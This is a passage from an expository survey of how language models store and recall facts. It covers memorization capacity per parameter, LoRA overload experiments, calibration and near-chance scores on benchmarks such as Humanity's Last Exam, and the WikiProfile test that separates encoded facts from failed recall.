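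*Exactness at Inference* explains the result by arguing that a model is reliable outside its training data only if it computes the same operations as the process that produced the data, rather than an approximation checked only in the training region. The paper also concludes that only a model that commits to a hypothesis from a class it represents exactly can certify which questions the data leave open.

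The criterion does not imply that every neural network fails outside its training range. The output of a ReLU network, a common type, is made of straight pieces. So is the function |x|, and a ReLU network trained on a range that includes the bend can continue it with practically no error at any distance. Straight pieces can only approximate x². A network with a smoother activation function, trained on x² between −3 and 3, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

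To learn a rule, a model must be able to represent it, and the training data must determine it. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on only three of them it would not produce the other 47.

A model can also be exact in one respect and approximate in another. In a second experiment, the target was 1/r², and one ensemble received only the distance *r*, so its predictions could not depend on direction. Its error stayed at about 0.05 at unseen angles but rose to 4.88 at unseen distances, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary ensemble. Disagreement among the distance-only networks was not a reliable sign of this error, and the ordinary networks disagreed by only 9% of their error.

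These results fit the criterion well, but they support a much narrower claim than the word "only" suggests. The chirp is a single artificial function without noise, and the two signals are not the only ways to measure uncertainty. The companion demonstrations use networks with one hidden layer and at most 128 units, so they provide little evidence about large pretrained models. The paper describes the criterion as an argument from observed patterns, not a theorem.

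The formula search also had a major advantage because its list of operations included the sine function, which allowed it to find the correct formula. After the experimenters removed sine from the list, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning. That formula was still clearly ahead of its rivals by the usual statistical measure. Its poor fit revealed the error, with a squared error of 0.022 on data that the correct formula reproduces almost perfectly. As with a misspecified posterior, a lead over other wrong hypotheses does not show that the winner is correct, and a poor fit would be harder to notice with noisy data.

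The division into determined and undetermined queries assumes that one knows how often the function repeats but not its shape. Someone who trusts the full formula can answer all the distant queries, and someone who knows neither the function's formula nor how often it repeats can answer none of them with certainty. The 56.3% figure therefore depends on this assumption as well as on the data.

Declining the determined queries is also right for someone who uses the ensemble, because the ensemble gets them wrong. A distance-based alarm fails here as a test of whether the data contain the answer, but it can still be a sensible guide to whether this model will find it. The experiment shows that a detector built for one of these questions can be misleading about the other.

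Finally, the criterion allows systems that combine both approaches. A neural network may suggest formulas or programs, as long as the final answer comes from running the chosen one. The warning therefore applies more to an answer that a network computes directly than to one from a correct program that the network found.

### How many bits a parameter can store

To estimate how the storage theorems' budget of *B* bits for facts relates to network size, experimenters train models on random data and divide the information stored by the number of parameters. Published estimates range from about 0.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

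In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) compare their own measurements with two earlier figures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained several kinds of transformer on invented biographies and measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used random sequences and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest network that got every one right. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more, and 0.72 to 1.80 for sets of 780 or fewer. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found lower figures in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. Their models, trained on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, stored about 0.5 bits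 per parameter with one layer and about 1 with twelve.

| Study | Material | Exposures to each item in training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | Fewer as the dataset grows | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 to 49,920 random facts | Up to 40,000 | 2.04–2.19 |
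| Basareh and colleagues | 45 to 780 random facts | Up to 40,000 | 0.72–1.80 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | Millions for the commonest, dozens for the rarest | 0.5–1 |

Part of the spread comes from the amount of training. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure halved when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues imitated natural text, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. With their settings, the most common sequence appeared about 4 million times in a twelve-layer model's training, and the rarest about 40 times. Many sequences may have stayed below the threshold because they appeared too rarely in training, rather than because the model lacked capacity.

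The studies also differ in what they count as stored. Basareh and colleagues required the network to get every fact in the set right, so a single persistent mistake meant the network was too small. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized only if the model predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly. A model that has partly learned many items would get little credit under either rule, although partial knowledge counts as stored information in the theory.

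Estimates of bits per parameter can depend even more on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues emphasize that the network's width, the length of the vectors inside it, needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the part of the network that processes the vectors had 4,617 parameters. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, which would be about 150 bits per parameter. But every name also had its own vector in a table that held 99% of all parameters. With the table included, the result is about 2.2 bits per parameter.

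One of their additional tests suggests that the total is the more stable measure. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of names from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the table. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Counted the same way, the two networks stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so most of the parameters removed from the table were needed elsewhere in the network.

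The quality of training can change how network size appears to scale with the number of facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts. The networks also gained nothing from patterns in the data, such as relations that hold in both directions. With thorough tuning, the required size grew much more slowly, and patterned data fitted into smaller networks. A failure to memorize therefore does not prove that a network is full, because better training might have found weights that hold the facts.

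Earlier training also affects how quickly a model memorizes. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences halfway through, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after seeing them once. The models seem to have learned how to memorize and to have carried that skill over to new material.

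After the second phase, the new sequences had largely displaced the first set. The team then combined the final model's attention heads with an earlier version of its feedforward network, which processes each token separately. This hybrid recalled the first set better than chance without any more training, which suggests that the feedforward network holds much of what the model has memorized.

None of these figures measures how much memory a commercial model has available for facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, enough for almost 1.9 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else, not even the names. Real models need their parameters for much else, and most rare facts appear in their training data far fewer than 1,000 times, so the practical limit for obscure facts may be much lower.

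### Adding invented facts to Qwen3 and DeepSeek models

Filling a whole language model with random facts would take an enormous experiment. In *The Cost of Compression*, the paper with the storage theorem, Wang and colleagues instead added a small adapter to existing models and tried to overload it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. The adapter's size is proportional to a number called its rank. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the table itself.

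Each invented fact connected a random name with a label from 0 to 9, so guessing gives an error of 0.9, and neither pretraining nor common sense can improve on that. The team trained the models on sentences stating the facts, then asked about them in forms not used in training. Because the team chose the facts, they could measure errors separately for names the model had and had not seen, which is not possible with an ordinary factual test.

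The most detailed test used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with adapters of several ranks. Every adapter stored small sets of facts with low error. As the number of facts grew, the error on names seen in training increased, first with low-rank adapters and later with high-rank ones. Two larger Qwen3 models and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern at a fixed rank. With the largest sets of facts, their errors approached 0.9, the level expected from guessing, even though training had included all of those facts.

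The DeepSeek model's error on names absent from its training data stayed near 0.9 regardless of the number of facts. Missing coverage should produce this pattern, while the rising error on names seen in training is a sign of imprecise storage.

The DeepSeek model also began to fail on paraphrased questions at smaller numbers of facts than on direct ones. If it gives the right label for a name in response to one question and the wrong label in response to another, the fact cannot be entirely absent from its weights. Some errors on seen names may therefore be failures to recall a stored fact, and the error rate on direct questions alone would underestimate how fragile the stored facts are.

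In another test, the answers to several questions followed from the same fact by a fixed rule. The error rose later than it did with the same number of questions whose answers were unrelated. This agrees with the extended version of the storage theorem.

The experiment supports the direction of these effects better than it supports the formula. An adapter's rank is only a proxy for its memory, and nobody knows how many bits a given rank can store. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights to adapt, the training method, the architecture and reduced numerical precision can all change how much an adapter retains. A larger adapter may also do better partly because it is easier to train. The tuning results of Basareh and colleagues make this a serious possibility, since the same kind of network appeared to have much less capacity when it was poorly trained.

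The test also differs from ordinary pretraining because the adapter had to learn a concentrated set of random facts after the rest of the model was trained, whereas pretraining mixes facts with everything else a model learns. The experiment shows that a model can be trained on a fact and still answer wrongly because it has too little effective memory to store it. It does not measure how often this causes the errors users encounter, and error rates alone do not measure how confident the wrong answers were.

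## What a near-chance test score shows

When Wang and colleagues overloaded their adapters, the error rate with ten possible labels rose toward 0.9, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy measures only the share of right answers, not how confident the model was, which wrong answers it chose or whether it did much better on some questions than on others. A near-chance score therefore doesn't show that the model was uncertain about everything in the test.

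### How many questions it takes to rule out luck

If a model guesses on *n* questions with a chance level of *p*, its score varies around *p* with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 four-option questions, that is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or 3.1 percentage points, so 95% of guessing models score within about 6 points of 25%. A score of 29% on such a test is therefore compatible with both guessing and a true accuracy of 34%.

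Small amounts of knowledge are hard to detect. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would exceed the guessers' range on only a little over a third of 200-question tests. To detect it 80% of the time, the test needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70)) / 0.05]² ≈ 610

questions. The first term keeps guessers below the threshold, and the second puts 80% of the better model's scores above it. For a true accuracy of 27%, the number rises to about 3,700. Asking the same 200 questions three times does not make it a 600-question test, because the model may repeat its lucky and unlucky choices.

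### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

Suppose two models each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. One always reports 50% confidence and the other always reports 95%. Their average log losses, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are

−ln 0.5 = 0.69

−½ ln 0.95 − ½ ln 0.05 = 1.52

Both models score exactly at chance, but only the first model's stated confidence reflects this. A user who acts on every answer the second model gives with 95% confidence would be wrong half the time.

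ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured this separately from accuracy. They gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Fifty questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The others tested spatial reasoning, exact calculation and recall of single words from well-known books.

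Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% can expect

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The comparison is harsh, though, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% gets 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's score even though both are perfectly calibrated. A fairer baseline for a model of accuracy *a* is the score it would get by always stating *a*, which is *a*(1 − *a*). The last column of the table gives this baseline.

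| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

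Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that scored below the guesser, but its varying confidence was still more useful than a constant figure would have been. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than a constant. The two best models tie on the Brier score because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

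On the unknowable questions, models typically stated 25% confidence. The stronger ones were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. This is odd, because nobody could answer these questions without having been there. Perhaps the options made the right answer easier to guess, since a person who invents three false colours for a kiosk may leave the true one looking the most natural. With 50 questions, chance alone could also produce scores from 13% to 37%. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 28%.

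A stated 25% is weak evidence that a model monitors its own knowledge. The prompt defined 25 as random guessing among four options, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the reported numbers may partly reflect how models follow instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a probability either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions but severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall. Apparently, it could recognize a type of question whose answer can't be found, but not its own mistakes on questions that look answerable.

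A model can also score at chance by refusing to answer. The benchmark counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model that refused every question could expect 25% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.1875, the same as a model that guessed every answer and honestly reported its confidence. Most refusals were on word-recall questions, and in most of those the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so it may have known the word.

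### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

A test on which models fail almost everything should make their uncertainty easy to see. The best-known example, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), has 2,500 questions written by subject experts, mostly at graduate level. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest need a short exact answer. Models also state their confidence with each answer. The answers are grouped by confidence, and the calibration error is the root mean square of the differences between average confidence and accuracy in each group.

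When the test launched in January 2025, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89 points. Phan and colleagues concluded that models often give wrong answers with high confidence and fail to recognize when a question is beyond them.

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then. The top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5, but no calibration figures. The table includes Scale's May 2026 results for the models named in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

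Part of the fall in calibration error follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy, so its error shrinks as it gets more questions right.

| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (launch) | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 (launch) | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
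| o3-mini (launch, text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second on Scale's leaderboard, autumn 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| First on Scale's leaderboard, autumn 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower calibration error than GPT-4o had, but each model's error is about equally close to that of an always-certain model with the same accuracy. The second-ranked entry has practically the same accuracy as Gemini and less than half the calibration error. Better accuracy therefore does not bring better calibration, though the second-ranked entry shows that a model can have both on very hard questions.

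The launch figures also need to be corrected for how the exam questions were selected. The organizers first tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 logged attempts passed this screening, and experts then chose among them. Phan and colleagues say this design partly explains the low scores, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

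The filter made below-chance scores likely on the multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed on these and left the rest blank could score up to 4.8%, and four of the eight models at launch scored less than that. A below-chance score suggests that the models were drawn to the wrong options, which the filter selected for, rather than that they knew nothing.

The same filter can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question and is right on 80% of them. If an examiner keeps only the questions the model got wrong and asks them again, the model will state 80% confidence and get none right. This effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used in the filtering, though they may share some weaknesses with the models that were.

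Errors in the exam can also make a model look overconfident, because a model that confidently contradicts a wrong answer key is counted as confidently wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the questions and revised faulty ones. On the revised subset, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45, so part of its apparent overconfidence on those questions came from mistakes in the exam. On the full exam, its calibration error fell only from 56 to 49, which is still close to the 52 it would get at the same 48% accuracy if it were always certain.

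Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

### What wrong answers can reveal

A model that scores at chance can still provide a lot of information. Suppose A, B, C and D are each the right answer equally often on a four-option test. A model picks the right answer 25% of the time and otherwise picks the option after it, with A following D. The table compares this model with a guesser and a model that always answers A. Each cell gives the percentages of A, B, C and D answers.

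| Right answer | Guesser | Picks the right option or the next one | Always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 75, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0, 25, 75, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0, 0, 25, 75 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 75, 0, 0, 25 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |

All three score 25%. Statisticians call such a breakdown of answers a confusion matrix. Before the shifted model answers, an observer needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits to identify the right option. If it answers C, the right option is B with probability 0.75 or C with probability 0.25, and the remaining uncertainty is

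−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits

Each answer therefore provides 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits, while answers from the guesser and the model that always answers A provide none. A model whose errors were evenly spread would need an accuracy of about 86% to provide 1.19 bits per answer. Anyone who notices the pattern can be right 75% of the time by choosing the option before the model's answer.

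A test too short to distinguish 25% from 30% can still reveal a strong pattern like this. On 200 questions, a guesser's confusion matrix will appear to contain about 0.03 bits of information per answer by chance, and rarely more than 0.06.

The letters a model chooses only reveal errors that depend on position. A model that applies a wrong rule may choose wrong options that appear under different letters, so the examiner has to sort the wrong options by the mistake that leads to them. In an arithmetic test, for example, one option in each question could be the result of forgetting to carry. A guesser would pick it in about a third of its errors. If a model picks it in 80% of its errors, it is following a procedure, and a short correction may help it more than a textbook would.

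Shuffling the options separates several of these cases. A model with a bias toward A will keep choosing A whatever the option contains. A model that follows a wrong rule will tend to choose the same content under its new letter. A model that guesses will follow neither the letter nor the content, and one whose answers are shifted will choose whatever option now comes after the right one. Shuffling also corrects the chance level. If 40% of the right answers in the original key are B, a model can score 40% by always choosing B.

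An average can also hide differences between subgroups. On a yes-or-no test with two equal halves, 90% accuracy in one half and 10% in the other average to 50%. Whether the answers are informative depends on how the questions are divided. If the halves are two subjects, the answers are informative about both, because reversing all the answers in the weak subject would give 90% accuracy there too. Each answer provides 0.53 bits to someone who knows which subject the question is from. But if one half contains the questions whose right answer is "yes" and the other those whose right answer is "no", the model answers "yes" 90% of the time in both halves, and its answers provide no information.

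Researchers have to choose the subgroups in advance or confirm them on new questions. If they divide 200 yes-or-no questions into 20 groups of ten, a pure guesser has about a 35% chance of getting at least nine right, or at most one right, in at least one group.

Real models produce both scattered and consistent errors. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, the removed-context study described earlier, gpt-4o-mini's answers without the passage varied on 43.8% of the questions and were consistently wrong on 10.2%. Almost one in five of the questions in these two groups therefore had a stable wrong answer. Another 13.5% of all questions were answered correctly with or without the passage, and the remaining 32.5% fell into none of these groups.

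One of these questions asked what AFC stands for. The missing passage was about the Super Bowl, so the expected answer was "American Football Conference". Without the passage, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation", which is a real organization and a reasonable reading of the initials. The question alone didn't give enough information to determine which meaning was intended, but the model gave a familiar answer without showing uncertainty.

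Even when a model's answers vary, agreement between samples can overstate its accuracy. In a subset of 148 questions that depended on the passage, accuracy without the passage was 5%, but the most common answer made up 52% of the samples on average. The study had selected this subset partly for varied answers, so it had already excluded questions that consistently drew the same wrong answer. Using agreement between samples as a confidence score would have overstated accuracy about tenfold.

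### When the format causes the failure

A model may have the relevant knowledge but be unable to use it in the form the test requires. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared several test formats on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, as in "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". One format counts the model as right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In another, the model must reply 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence is correct. Chance is 50% in both.

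The post-trained Llama 3 8B scored 79% on the probability test and 57% on the question. A researcher who used only the question would conclude that the model had learned little about subject-verb agreement, when most of the failure came from the format. The grammatical sentence came first in about half the pairs, so a preference for "1" could not raise the score. Such a preference could still produce a score near 50%, because a model that always replies "1" gets about half the pairs right.

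Chen and Jumelet describe an earlier study of this kind, in which Dentella and colleagues had models judge whether single sentences were grammatical. Accuracy was near chance and the models tended to answer "yes", which is the uninformative kind of 90–10 split. Hu and Levy objected that the task also requires a model to follow instructions, so failing it does not show that the model lacks the grammar.

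A model can score higher on the question than on the probability test. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 82% on the question after post-training and 76% on the probability test. Chen and Jumelet turned off the models' written reasoning, so the results do not show how well these models would do if they could work out an answer in writing first.

Comparing formats is much less useful when both scores are low. For the 36 languages with the least text on the web, the largest models averaged between 61% and 69% on the probability test, compared with 92% to 99% for the seven languages with the most. If a model scores 60% on the probability test, its question score can fall only ten points before it reaches chance. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the gap between the formats was 23 points for the best-supported languages and 3.5 points for the least-supported. The gap was smaller for the least-supported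 languages because the model's probability score was already close to chance, not because the model was better at expressing what it knows in them.

This explanation does not cover every result. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the gap was 4.7 points for the least-supported languages and 3.8 for the best-supported, so the contrast appears mainly in smaller models. The averages also hide wide variation among the least-supported languages, where accuracy ranged from at or below chance to far above it, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Part of this spread is luck, because many of these languages have few test sentences.

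The probability test may understate the models' ability. When Chen and Jumelet put a short cue in the target language, equivalent to "This is a sentence in German", before each sentence, scores rose most in the languages with little web text. For about a third of the least-supported languages, they had to use a substitute for a full translation of the cue. The gains still show that a low score in one format, or even two, may depend on how the test presents the sentences.

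### When a chance score does indicate uncertainty

The best evidence that a model is uncertain is its confidence on individual questions. On a four-option test, an uncertain model should give each option a probability near 25% on most questions. Average confidence is not enough, because a model that gives one option 100% and the other three 0% also averages 25%. Hints in the prompt can change the confidence a model states, so it helps to compare stated confidence with token probabilities where available.

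General uncertainty about the questions is a good explanation for a near-chance score if the wrong answers show no preference for a letter, a type of mistake or the content of particular options. Accuracy should also stay near chance in subgroups chosen beforehand and when the format changes, and the test needs enough questions to rule out any accuracy that would matter in use.

We can conclude little from even perfectly scattered errors without the confidence figures. On invented names the model had never seen, its error had to be near 0.9 whether it was uncertain or completely sure of each wrong label. A model may also have learned from the grading of earlier tests to give a specific answer even when it assigns that answer a low probability.

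The conclusion also applies only to the kind of question in the test. Nearly all the models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did well on exact calculation, although the same models stated 25% for the kiosk in Madrid. Uncertainty about a fact does not show whether the model never saw the fact or failed to recall it.

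## Question-based tests that tell missing facts from failed recall

Researchers can ask about the same fact in several ways to tell whether a model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. If the model answers correctly in one setting but not in another, its weights may hold the fact. Two tests from 2026 use this idea. In one, the model continues the passage from which it may have learned the fact, and in the other, it receives the first token of the right answer.

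### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two prompts test whether a model has stored this fact. The first asks the model to continue the article's text after the words "along with bassist". The second gives the same passage but ends with a question about the bassist's name, because models trained to answer questions may continue a sentence plausibly without stating the fact.

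Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask in different words who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band he formed with the three musicians. Direct questions always ask for what comes later in the source text, and reverse questions for what comes earlier. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

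g = right / (right + wrong)

The definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if g > 0.5 on **at least one** of the two passage prompts.
- A model knows a fact if g > 0.5 on **all four** questions without the passage.

The team measured knowledge with and without "thinking", their term for reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They measured encoding only without thinking, because a model that reasons could work out the answer from other facts.

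### Five profiles

Combining these results gives five profiles for a fact.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer or made a good guess, or the passage prompts may have missed a fact it had stored. Facts that a model knew without thinking but did not encode made up less than 0.5% of cases, so the team gave them no profile. Their rarity suggests that the passage prompts seldom miss a fact the model can easily recall.

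The term "recall failure" covers only facts that a model cannot recall even with thinking. A model that must answer immediately also fails on facts in the "recall with thinking" profile.

### What 13 models stored and recalled

The team tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each of the four main profiles for eight of the models.

| | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
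|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet Gemini 3 Pro could not directly recall 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and for GPT-5 the share was 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% to 12%. Of the facts that GPT-5.2 failed to produce both with and without thinking, more than 70% were encoded but not recalled.

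In Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily recall them better.

The second half of that conclusion depends on whether recall failures are counted as a share of all facts or only of the facts a model encoded. From smallest to largest, the four Gemma models directly recalled 6%, 24%, 37% and 47% of the facts they had encoded, so recall also improved with scale. Recall failures became more common among all facts because a model can fail to recall only what it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded far more than the smallest model's 14%.

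### Rare facts and reversed questions

Researchers have long known that models do worse on obscure facts, and they usually blamed limited storage. To test this, the team used page views as a rough measure of how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most viewed pages and 63.3% from the least viewed, a gap of 21 points. Ten of the 13 models had a clearly larger gap in recall than in storage. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts.

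Reverse questions were also harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Earlier researchers named this asymmetry the reversal curse. One explanation is that training on "A is B" stores a link from A to B but not from B to A.

The multiple-choice results seem to contradict that explanation. When the right answer was among four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

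However, a link in one direction would be enough to pass the multiple-choice test. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model that can only recall a bassist from the band's name could check each band and find the one with Bobby Paterson. Wrong options may also be easier to eliminate when the question is reversed. In the published example, one of the four bands is Friends Again, which the question rules out by mentioning its former members. The result still supports a failure of recall in the broader sense, because the weights hold enough information to pick out the band, but the model does not produce its name unaided.

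Limiting the analysis to encoded facts could also have made reverse questions look harder than direct ones, since the passage prompts have the same answers as the direct questions. The team repeated the analysis on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people and places. Reverse questions were still harder in both analyses.

The team compared formal and conversational wordings in 104 tests and found no significant difference in overall success rates after correcting for the number of tests. But a model could still answer correctly under one wording and fail under the other on many individual facts, as long as the failures balanced out.

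### What thinking adds

In models trained to reason before they answer, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered a much smaller share of the facts they had not encoded, which the paper gives as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The profile percentages fit the wider range, since they imply about 19% for GPT-5-mini. For the strongest models, this share is based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered roughly six of them.

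Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

This is surprising because the questions need no calculation or chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations.

Thinking may make the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. More variety would also mean that fewer questions get the right answer nearly every time. The models trained to reason improved on both measures, so variety cannot be the main explanation for their gains. The Gemma models with 4 billion parameters or more, which were only instructed to reason and not trained to, produced at least one right answer more often but became less consistent, so variety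 may be the main explanation for their results.

A model may also infer the answer. It could reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club and that new bands played there. The third possibility is that thinking helps the model recall a stored fact, for instance because the related details it writes down act as cues.

The much lower recovery rate for unencoded facts favours recall over inference, because a model can infer an answer it has not stored. But a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The team acknowledges this and prefers recall as the simpler explanation for facts that need only one step. They also cite a concurrent study in which Gekhman and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to extra computation and partly to related facts that the model generates first. The two studies share authors, so the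 second is not fully independent support.

A fact counts as recalled with thinking if the model gets it wrong without thinking and right with thinking. The profiles do not subtract facts that the model gets right without thinking but wrong with it, so adding up the known profiles slightly overstates how well a model does with thinking switched on.

### Two chances to show storage, four ways to fail recall

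The definition of knowledge is stricter than that of encoding, because a model must pass four out of four prompts to know a fact but only one out of two to encode it. Suppose a model has a 93% chance of passing each prompt, whether or not the prompt includes the passage, and the results are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of facts but know only 0.93⁴ = 75%, a gap of about 25 points even though the passage made no difference.

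The same arithmetic can turn a modest difference between popular and rare facts into a large one.

| | Passes a single prompt | Encoded | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 96% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| Rare facts | 89% | 98.8% | 62.7% |

These invented pass rates differ by 7 points, but the gap is 1 point for encoding and 22 points for knowledge. The 22-point gap is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point recall gap. The finding that models miss rare facts mainly because of poor recall could therefore come partly from how the test counts successes.

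In practice, results are correlated because two wordings of one question ask for the same answer. If all failures fell on the same facts, requiring four successes instead of one would not lower the share of facts counted as known. GPT-5's pass rates were 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reverse questions. It would know about 61% of its encoded facts if the two were independent and 74% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. It actually knew about 65%, which is closer to the figure for independence. If only the direct questions counted, GPT-5 would fail to recall 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%.

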